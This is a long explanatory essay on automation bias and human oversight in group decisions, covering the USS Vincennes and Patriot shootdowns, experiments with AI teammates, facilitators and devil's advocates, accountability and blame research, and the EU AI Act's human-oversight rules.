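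Pilots disliked the first courses, which borrowed from business schools and assessed personality and leadership style. Airlines later moved to specific behaviours that instructors could observe in simulated flights. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of the training. Pilots generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but the review could not establish whether it made flying safer. Accidents are rare, and aircraft and procedures improved over the same years, so falling accident rates may not be due to the training.

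The training keeps the captain in charge. A junior pilot needs a way to change the captain's mind, but the crew still needs someone who can decide. Fabre argues that hierarchy helps in emergencies, such as the 2009 landing on the Hudson River, and that its absence contributed to the crash of a Rio–Paris flight with two first officers at the controls.

Shively and Lachter of NASA propose extending the training to include automation as a member of the crew. An automated system would state its confidence and reasons, evaluate the pilot's proposals, and accept information that its sensors don't provide. For example, a pilot choosing where to land with a sick passenger may have better information about nearby hospitals than the system does. Pilots and automation would also have "working agreements" set in advance. One agreement might let the automation follow a route by itself but require it to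 alert the pilot if it detects a hazard.

Shively and colleagues note that fear won't keep automation from speaking up, but that designers still have to get people to listen appropriately. They propose treating automation like a crew member, but don't test whether this improves decisions. If a system objects as persistently as a colleague, people may give in when it is wrong, and a junior pilot who disagrees would have to contradict the system as well as colleagues.

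### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an airliner carrying about 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the airliner had just taken off from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares what the crew said with recordings from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system.

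| Minutes after take-off | What happened on the Vincennes | Altitude recorded by Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 fighter | 6,160 feet |
| 4 | An officer calls out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft | 7,000 feet |
| 5 | The captain holds fire at 20 miles, where he had planned to engage | 10,000 feet |
| 6 | Crew members report that the aircraft is descending | 11,230 to 12,000 feet |
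| 7 | The ship launches two missiles | 12,950 feet |

The first mistake probably came from a separate console that reads aircraft identification signals. The supervisor had selected the airliner on it at take-off, but the console kept picking up signals from the area around the airport after the plane had left. It then displayed a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground. Aegis never recorded that code for the airliner.

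An officer on the Vincennes, who had noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up to say it might be commercial. The captain raised his hand in acknowledgement, and nobody else in the room questioned the report that it was an F-14. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, two crew members recognised the aircraft as a regular airline flight. One of them recalled that they had told the officer directing the ship's weapons, who didn't remember hearing it. The heavily redacted published report doesn't describe anyone passing this to the Vincennes.

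The crew believed the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. He thought that the officer coordinating the ship's air defence was inexperienced and weak, so he took the lead himself. He reported the aircraft's approach whenever the internal radio circuit was free, and ended up shouting. According to several accounts, he said it was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The investigators suggest that stress led him to distort the data to fit his expectations, but also that he may have misread the display or that others may have mistaken the distances he reported for altitudes.

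The captain's main adviser on air threats passed on the reports that the plane was descending without checking the console in front of him. He later said, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain was watching the gunboats on large screens that couldn't show altitude. Three other crew members supported the reports, but it isn't clear that they reached this conclusion independently.

A steep authority gradient doesn't explain this failure, because the most influential person was a petty officer who was as assertive as training courses recommend. His reports also matched what everyone feared, since intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend and Iran had recently moved F-14s to the airport. The officer who doubted them proposed a different identification for the aircraft, but the report doesn't record him asking anyone to check its altitude. Encouraging people to speak up helps only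 if someone then checks what they say against the evidence.

The reviewing commanders disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and hadn't answered repeated warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* notes that Crowe had first told the public that the plane was diving.

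Later accounts sometimes overstate what Aegis could identify. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. According to the Department of Defense, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to do that. Its altitude data was correct, and the investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

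### The Patriot missile crews

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews using Patriot, the Army's air-defence missile system, mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains the first case. As the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the Patriot crew. The system sent the aircraft an identification request and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

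The British inquiry found that the software's definition of such a missile was too broad because it covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Much of the crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of aircraft in the area. They also didn't have the codes for a second identification signal. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

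The published summary shows that the crew believed the software and had little else to consult. It doesn't record what they said to each other, so we can't tell whether anyone had doubts. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedure.

In the second case, the software had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that a military investigation traced the pilot's death to operators at two Patriot batteries.

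The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, so even a very low rate of false alarms endangered those aircraft. Patriot probably stopped all nine missiles, so slowing every decision would also have been risky. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

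Having a person approve each launch isn't enough if that person has no basis for refusing. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the incidents a human operator confirmed the wrong target. Army psychologist John Hawley, quoted in Breaking Defense, concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

The Vincennes crew needed to check a colleague's claim against the display, while the Patriot crew needed to verify the display itself using other information. Advice to trust the machine more, or less, would have helped one crew and harmed the other. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame for both incidents on how the military bought and developed the software, and argues that changing the Army's culture could not have prevented the Patriot malfunction. That is a good reason to fix the software too, but a crew that can question a classification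 may still catch the errors that remain.

The problem persisted in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Nobody died. The U.S. Navy listed a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes, meaning that crew members didn't intervene firmly enough to stop the mistake. According to Janes, the Navy also blamed too little joint training and poor cohesion across the strike group.

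### When the boss and the AI agree

Someone who disagrees with a superior may also have to contradict an AI, which adds to the pressure to give in. Some of that pressure is reasonable, because two independent judges who agree are usually right. Suppose that, when judging whether a scan shows a fracture, a junior doctor is right about 80 percent of the time, a senior doctor about 85 percent and an AI about 90 percent, and their errors are independent. When the senior doctor and the AI agree and the junior doctor disagrees, the junior doctor is right about 7 percent of the time.

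| Who disagrees with the junior doctor | Chance that the junior is right |
|---|---|
| The senior doctor, with no AI involved | 41% |
| The AI and the senior, who judged separately | 7% |
| The AI and the senior, who copied the AI's answer | 31% |

The junior who sees only that the senior and the AI both disagree can't tell whether their own chance of being right is 7 or 31 percent. If they assume the senior judged separately when the senior actually copied the AI, they will give up too easily. Even a 7 percent chance may justify speaking up, since looking at the scan again takes two minutes and a missed fracture can do lasting harm.

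Researchers have tested parts of this situation. In the experiment with a tool for predicting reoffending, some groups used the tool to settle their disputes. In the study of advice from several AIs, people kept their correct answers much more often when one AI disagreed with a wrong majority. Neither experiment included a boss, and the simulator study of first officers didn't include an AI adviser. The claim that juniors object less when an AI supports their superior is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. An AI that supports the junior could make them more likely to object by giving them something to cite.

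### When engineers ask the AI first

AI may also change whether a doubt reaches a colleague. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its staff and interviewed 53 for a 2025 internal study. The study reports that people took questions to Claude that they would once have taken to colleagues, and that junior staff asked senior staff fewer questions.

A new engineer can ask Claude a basic question without embarrassment, and may arrive at the meeting with a better objection. But asking a question is also one of the easiest ways to challenge a superior. By asking "Has anyone tested the backup?", an engineer can alert the lead to a problem without accusing anyone of missing it. If the engineer asks Claude instead and gets a reassuring answer, the lead never hears the question.

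The study didn't measure whether staff raised fewer objections, so this risk is also an inference. Its evidence is self-reported by staff at a company that makes the AI they were using, and other workplaces may differ. A team lead can check more directly by asking people to bring the questions they asked an AI about a decision and the answers they still doubt.

### A procedure for the meeting

A team that has time to meet can make objections easier to raise by changing the order in which people speak. For tonight's software release, it could do the following:

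1. As in the committee procedure described earlier, everyone writes down their view before any discussion, here so that nobody can adjust it to match the lead's. They add one thing they would check. The new engineer writes "test the backup".
2. Junior members present their views before senior ones. Once the lead has argued for the release, raising the backup means contradicting the lead, but before then it is only information. If juniors still hold back, the chair can read out the notes without names.
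3. The team looks at the AI's recommendation after everyone has spoken. This shows whether the lead and the AI reached the same answer separately, provided that neither had seen the other's.
4. A named person argues against the AI's recommendation. Objecting is then part of someone's job and doesn't look disloyal. The role should rotate, but a member with real doubts should get it first, because someone who is only playing a part may choose weak arguments. (Some teams give this role to an AI, which raises problems of its own.)

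The chair should then repeat each objection, name someone to check it and say when the team will hear the result. Just acknowledging an objection, as the captain of the Vincennes did by raising his hand, is not enough. If restoring the backup on a spare machine takes 20 minutes, the team can run that test before it releases anything, and the lead can still make the decision, knowing the result.

Each step has a plausible reason, but the experiments described here don't test the procedure as a whole. A team can keep the written notes and later count how many objections were right and how many of those changed the decision. If junior members' notes often contain correct objections that nobody discussed, the chair is still not getting those objections heard.

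An emergency leaves no time for written views, so teams have to choose their checks in advance. The captain of the Vincennes decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of the aircraft, and the Patriot crew had about one minute. After the Vincennes disaster, Crowe recommended that an officer confirm important reports, such as one that an aircraft is descending, before the captain acts on them. The investigators also asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens. A software team can agree on a similar rule for outages, for example that nobody deletes a database until a second person has read its name aloud from the screen.

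## Giving the AI a part in a group discussion

A team that can't find anyone willing to argue against a plan can give the job to an AI. Researchers have also tried AI as an ordinary member of a group, as a facilitator that guides the discussion, and as a messenger that passes on a junior member's views anonymously. Each role can affect both the quality of the decision and people's standing, meaning whether others listen to them and whether they feel they belong.

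### When each person holds different facts

A group has the most to gain from discussion when each member knows something the others don't. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each person's own facts favour a wrong answer and the group can find the right one only by pooling what its members know. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025), student teams acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four pilots. Each pilot had ten attributes, and the best pilot, Gamma, had the most good ones.

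| | What one member sees | What the whole team knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 3 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |
| Each of the other three pilots | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

Everyone knew Gamma's bad points and the other pilots' good points. Most of Gamma's good points were private, meaning that only one member knew each of them. Mentioning a few private facts isn't enough to solve the task. If the team mentions every fact that all its members know and a third of the private facts, Gamma has three good points and three bad, while each of the other pilots still has four good and two bad. Gamma draws level only when the team has mentioned half the private facts.

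Groups seldom get that far, because people tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Listeners can confirm a fact they already know, but they have to trust the speaker about one they don't.

### The AI as a member

Zercher and colleagues studied 215 students in 81 teams. The students had ten minutes to memorise their facts and up to 30 minutes to talk face to face. Twenty-five teams had three people and no AI. In 28 teams, three people could also consult Alex, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 that had all 40 facts. The other 28 teams had two people and a version of Alex that had only the facts a third person would have held. The researchers introduced Alex as part of the team but didn't tell the students how much information it had.

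Teams whose chatbot had every fact chose Gamma significantly more often than all-human teams. Teams whose chatbot had only some of the facts did no better than all-human teams. Gamma was chosen by 7 of the 25 all-human teams and 8 of the 28 teams with the partly informed chatbot. In all eight of the latter, someone had favoured Gamma before the discussion.

The fully informed chatbot recommended Gamma, while the partly informed one recommended a rival. The experiment shows that a team benefits from a source that already has all the facts, a useful but unsurprising result. In a workplace, someone has to collect those facts first. Once they are in one document, the team may be able to compare the options without an AI member.

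An AI member may also lower the standing of the people in the group. *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) describes a July 2026 study by Nia Nixon and colleagues, which compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. The teams spent 18 minutes in a text chat discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI talked the most and added the least new information. Students in the teams with an AI responded less to one another and reported lower belonging and status. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued they felt.

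Graffius, a consultant, points out that the teams with AI had one fewer person. Each student in those teams had only one other human to talk to, which may explain part of the difference. The AI was also a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with a fixed personality and a limit of 50 tokens (a few dozen words) per message. A quieter AI might have done less harm. The study also had no strong measure of decision quality, so it can't show whether the AI improved the teams' decisions despite the social harm.

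Other experiments also suggest that an AI member tends to take up a large share of a group's discussion. In *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026), teams of two people and an AI divided the talking less evenly by word count than teams of three people, though not by number of turns. People responded to the AI's contributions less than to each other's, perhaps because they often accepted what the AI said without much discussion. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (2025) describes GPT-4 teammates that often took over the planning and drove the group's decisions.

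An AI can influence a group without making a recommendation. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl and colleagues, 2024) reports that when people in a group shared one AI assistant, its language affected how they spoke and what they paid attention to. If an assistant keeps mentioning scan times, a hospital committee may spend its meeting on them and hardly discuss staffing.

First impressions of an AI teammate may not last. In *Out of sync* (2026), 48 students worked in 17 teams with an AI teammate for five weeks. Some teams had an agent designed to be supportive, and others had one that focused on the thinking. Teams with the supportive agent rated their collaboration lower than the others at first but higher by the end, so a single session would have favoured the agent whose teams later gave lower ratings.

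### The AI as a facilitator

A facilitator manages the discussion and leaves the decision to the group. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested LLM facilitators at Google DeepMind with 879 people. The participants divided $7,200 of real money among nine charities, in groups of three that considered three charities at a time. Each person privately proposed a split, discussed it with the others for five minutes in a text chat, and then proposed a split again. The researchers measured consensus by how similar the three proposals were.

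The first study compared three AI models as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, compared having no facilitator with having one of two kinds of AI facilitator. One summarised the discussion, and the other looked for common problems, such as agreement without reasons, and asked questions about them. Neither kind significantly increased consensus. Groups usually agreed closely after talking even without a facilitator, which left little room for improvement. In the first round, half the groups scored above 91 out of 100.

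The facilitators did affect where the money went. People gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the AI that asked questions than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the AI that summarised. Judging by the transcripts, the facilitators often repeated one member's unusual proposal, which gave it more weight. This analysis was exploratory, and there was no correct way to split the money, so it doesn't show that the facilitators made the decisions worse. But when a chair brings in a "neutral" AI to take notes, its summaries can change the result.

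Participants preferred having a facilitator, and nearly 200 of their comments credited it with including people. But in the chat logs, turns were about as unevenly divided with a facilitator as without one, and people took slightly fewer of them, 14 per round instead of 15. Ratings of feeling heard did not rise either. An organisation that judges an AI facilitator by a satisfaction survey could easily conclude, wrongly, that quiet members are speaking more.

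The charity task gave everyone the same information, so a facilitator had no private facts to draw out. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) instead used a hidden profile, a task in which group members hold different facts. Their 281 groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a message asking everyone to share what they knew, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds. The AI increased how much information people shared, mainly by getting the least active members to contribute more. But neither the AI nor the human facilitators significantly changed which city the groups chose.

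A newer experiment had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates. A facilitator based on GPT-5 read each new message and estimated how much the group would benefit from a summary, a prompt to a quiet member or an argument for another candidate. It posted only when one of these scored above 70 out of 100. Its only information about the candidates was what people wrote in the chat.

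| | No facilitator | AI messages each member privately | AI messages the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Private facts shared about the best candidate, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The increase in correct decisions is probably not due to chance, though its size is uncertain. Only the facilitator that addressed the whole group clearly increased the sharing of private facts, and participants also found it more usable.

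The researchers counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with a facilitator were also much more likely to vote unanimously for a candidate, so some of the improvement may have come from persuading the third member of groups where two were already right. Persuading that member would matter less in a committee that decides by majority.

Several differences could explain why this facilitator succeeded where GPT-4o failed. It used a newer model, waited for a suitable moment and could argue against an early favourite. The task may also have been easier. Córdova and colleagues told participants to count each candidate's "exceptional" ratings, and the members' information pointed to different candidates, which gave them something to argue about. In Alsobay and colleagues' task, every member's facts favoured the same wrong city. A group that agrees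 from the start has little reason to keep looking and is the hardest kind for a facilitator to help.

### Counterarguments and anonymous messages

An AI can play devil's advocate without the career risk a person may face for annoying powerful colleagues. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues developed a devil's advocate based on a language model for groups that receive AI advice. Lee, Hwang and colleagues then tested the idea in groups where one person had less power than the rest (*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, 2026).

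The 96 Korean participants formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups had 20 minutes in a text chat to choose whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The seniors' instructions favoured a safe option, while the junior's favoured a bold one. The junior believed the seniors would decide whether to award a bonus, which made disagreeing with them feel risky.

Each group did one task without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, the AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a question. In the other 12, it did the same, and the junior could send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this feature. Afterwards, everyone rated the experience from 1 to 7. Psychological safety here means feeling able to disagree without being punished for it.

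| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised when the AI made its own counterarguments. In interviews, some said the AI made the atmosphere more flexible or that they no longer felt like the only one who disagreed. But their psychological safety didn't change significantly.

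The table's first column combines both sets of juniors, which hides a difference between them. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) appears to cover the same 12 groups that had counterarguments only. Those juniors averaged 3.67 for psychological safety without AI and 4.08 with it, a small rise that could be chance. The juniors who could send private messages must then have averaged about 4.83 without AI, so their fall to 3.17 was larger than the table suggests. Because the scores match, the 2025 paper is also not independent confirmation of the benefits.

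Relaying messages seems to have failed because the seniors dismissed whatever the AI posted. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one of them said. Juniors lost nothing when the seniors ignored the AI's own arguments, but when the ignored argument was theirs, they had to watch it happen and couldn't defend it without revealing that they had sent it. Juniors also had to follow the discussion, write to the AI and wait for its next turn, by which time the conversation might have moved on.

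The evidence that relaying messages increased participation is weak. Juniors typed more but did not send more messages, and the increase in typing was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. With only 12 juniors using each version, a few people could also have heavily influenced the results. The drop in psychological safety is better supported, but it needs testing in groups where the seniors know that some of the AI's messages come from a colleague.

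### Being heard and changing the decision

About 80 percent of the final decisions matched the seniors' preference, counting the tasks with and without AI together. Lee and Lee conclude that neither version of the AI was enough to change what groups decided, but the study was too small to establish this. Groups made only 12 decisions with each version, so even a fall from 80 to 50 percent could have been due to chance.

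The 80 percent doesn't show that the seniors treated the junior unfairly, either. Three of the four people in each group had instructions that favoured the safe option, so a simple vote would usually have chosen it. Neither option was objectively correct, so a senior could listen carefully to the case for the bold option and still reasonably prefer the safe one. Lee and colleagues measured being heard by the juniors' ratings and how much they wrote, and the outcome by whose option won, so a junior could score well on being heard and still lose the vote.

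When a task has a right answer, it is easier to see when a group has heard information but not used it. Zercher and colleagues recorded the discussions and counted the facts that came up. Teams with the partly informed chatbot mentioned 86 percent of the facts that everyone had and 58 percent of the private ones. If those facts were spread evenly among the pilots, an average team would have heard about 4.3 good points and 2.6 bad ones for Gamma, and about 3.4 good and 3.5 bad for each rival. That was enough to choose Gamma, but 20 of the 28 teams chose someone else.

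A fact may not affect the decision even after someone mentions it. Others may forget it, doubt it because they can't confirm it, or have already settled on an answer. Getting quiet members to talk solves none of these problems. Writing each fact where everyone can see it helps members remember it, and asking them to compare the full lists of facts before they vote makes it harder to stay with a first impression.

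A team's chair can check whether people are heard in meetings by counting how many objections received an answer. The chair can also check whether the discussion changed anything by comparing members' final preferences with the ones they wrote down beforehand. If every objection gets a polite reply but hardly anyone ever changes their preference, either the first preferences are very good or the replies are a formality.

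### Which role to choose

Most of these experiments used strangers or students in a single session, usually a text chat of five to 20 minutes. Participants in senior roles held their rank only for an afternoon, and a junior who annoyed them could lose a small bonus but not a promotion. The results can show that an AI's role affects how people talk, but not how large the effect would be among colleagues who have worked together for years.

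All the models are also well behind today's best. A newer one would probably write better summaries and notice more of what a group has overlooked. But it might not make people feel more included, since better arguments can take up just as much of the conversation. Seniors might give a stronger model's answers more weight, which would help juniors whose views match those answers and make things harder for juniors whose views don't.

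On this evidence, the most reasonable role to try first is a facilitator that addresses the whole group, especially when members know different facts. On the hospital committee choosing between a scanner and two more nurses, the finance officer may know the scanner's maintenance cost while the head nurse knows how many shifts go unfilled. The AI can ask each of them what only they know and keep a visible list. It should list every proposal, with the number of people who support it, so that its summaries don't accidentally promote one member's idea. The chair should also limit how often the AI posts.

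The same AI can openly raise one or two counterarguments of its own before the vote. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring each member to reply briefly, because a junior member can feel worse if everyone ignores a counterargument. If the AI's counterargument is "What happens if the scanner breaks down in its first year?", each member has to answer it before the committee votes.

Making the AI a full member of the group is harder to justify. Full membership makes most sense when the AI has information the group lacks, and members then need to know what information it has and what it is missing. But the group can get the information it lacks by asking the AI specific questions, without giving it a turn in every exchange.

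By default, the AI should not present a junior member's message as its own. If someone needs anonymity, the message should at least be labeled as a colleague's, and the sender should approve the wording and choose when it appears. Even this may not protect a junior member in a group of four, where everyone can guess who disagrees. Someone who would face serious retaliation needs a way to raise the objection with a person outside the group who has the authority to act on it.

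## Assigning responsibility for the final decision

After group members have heard the AI's advice and each other's objections, someone has to make the decision and answer for the result. Organisations often hope that making one person responsible will also lead that person to check the AI more carefully. Experiments only partly support this, and the effect depends largely on what the person has to answer for.

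### Making people answerable

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested the idea in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, using students and a flight simulation like those described earlier. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions afterwards made fewer omission and commission errors than students who had nothing to justify. Having to justify other parts of the job, such as the joystick task, did not reduce these errors.

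A student who expects questions about the joystick has a reason to watch the target instead of the gauges. Similarly, a claims reviewer whose manager counts only claims per hour has a reason to work quickly instead of checking each claim carefully. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that time pressure, productivity targets and hierarchy can make it rational for staff to routinely accept an AI's output. If an organisation tells reviewers they are responsible for accuracy but rewards them for speed, they will probably prioritise speed.

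Professional pilots responded differently from the students. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, requiring pilots to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors.

This second result is a correlation, because the researchers could not assign the feeling of accountability at random. Careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable, or checking everything may have made pilots feel more accountable. The researchers also found the pattern by searching the data afterwards, which makes a chance finding more likely. The result therefore doesn't show that persuading a careless pilot to feel accountable would change how that pilot flies. The accountability the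 researchers imposed may have failed because professional pilots already answer for their flying, so one more demand in a simulator added little.

Later experiments also had mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors than those with the better one, but only when they were not held accountable. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people selected job applicants with an AI's help. They checked more when told that the system could make errors, but not when told that they were responsible for the decision. This matches Skitka's finding that flight crews followed fewer wrong directives after learning about the errors that automation causes.

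An organisation should tell reviewers how the AI tends to fail and what they will have to explain, such as which document they checked. Telling them only that they are responsible gives them nothing specific to do.

### Which mistake is easier to defend

People who expect blame may choose the answer that is easiest to defend instead of the one most likely to be right. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI's findings might affect blame in court in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Members of the public read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. For the bleed, 50 percent sided with the patient when the AI had also missed it, and 73 percent did when the AI had found it. For the cancer, the figures were 64 and 79 percent.

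The radiologist made the same mistake in each version. Some extra blame is reasonable when an AI has given a warning, because the warning is a reason to look again. But an AI that raises many false alarms will sometimes be right about a shadow that a competent radiologist would dismiss. People tended to side with the patient less often when they also learned the AI's error rate.

Blame can change what a doctor does even when the doctor's judgement is good. Suppose a doctor rechecks a disputed scan and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the AI is wrong. If both mistakes are equally harmful to the patient, the doctor should override the AI. But if wrongly overriding it brings twice as much blame as wrongly following it, the expected blame is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for overriding and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for following. A doctor who wants to minimise blame will follow the AI unless the chance that it is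 wrong exceeds two-thirds.

Giving standard care doesn't always protect a doctor who rejects an AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults stories in which a treatment harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended nonstandard care, participants did not judge doctors more favourably for rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

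Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real juries hear experts and lawyers for days. The experiments still show why a doctor might reasonably fear overriding an AI. A hospital can reduce that fear by judging whether the doctor checked the evidence and had a good reason, and by applying the same standard to doctors who followed the AI.

An AI can also make people feel less responsible. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision aids can weaken users' sense that they are making a moral choice. MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) describes research in which using an AI made people seem less responsible for racially biased decisions. People may therefore follow an AI partly because they can blame it.

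### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls wrongly on a human operator who had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, except that the operator takes the blame to protect the system and its makers.

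One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and made mistakes, and they got much of the blame, but the control room's designers had given them misleading information.

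*Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars when Both Make Mistakes* (2020), by Awad and colleagues, gives some experimental support for Elish's argument. Participants read about cases in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

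Accidents with Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, show why it can be wrong to look for a single culprit. Kahn and colleagues report that the driver in the first fatal American crash had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. American regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers appeared to have misused the system in foreseeable ways, and concluded that its design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. A driver who ignores warnings is at fault, but that doesn't excuse a company that could have predicted the behaviour.

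Elish's cases can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed, and the MIT research suggests that an AI sometimes shields its users from blame. Her argument still gives organisations good reason to check, before naming someone as responsible, that the person has the information to spot an error, enough time to look for it and the authority to reject the AI's answer. If a manager allows 90 seconds for a claim that takes ten minutes to check, the manager should be held responsible for the resulting errors.

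### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

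The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a person in a crowd by their face. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which include many of the situations where a false match could do the most harm.

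Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 of the Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise how it divides responsibility. The provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, while the deployer (the organisation using the system) has to assign competent people to oversee the system. Yet the bias also depends on workload, motivation and other conditions that the deployer controls. They add that a violation would be hard to prove, because often nobody can establish what an unbiased decision would have been.

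Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal because it may not prevent errors. Pilots who knew that a fire message alone was not enough to diagnose an engine fire still shut the engine down. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards accompanying the AI Act should refer to current research on automation bias, which would let regulators ask for measures that have worked in tests.

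Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it without changing its wording:

| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as education, asylum and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

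Most systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The 2026 regulation also softened a separate duty to train staff about AI. Organisations must take measures to support staff's knowledge of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

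### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based "solely" on automated processing, without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation might try to avoid the prohibition by having an employee approve every result.

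The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, made it harder for a company that produces credit scores to place responsibility for decisions on the lenders that use them. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her her score but would not reveal how it had weighted the information used to calculate the score. It said that the lenders made the decisions.

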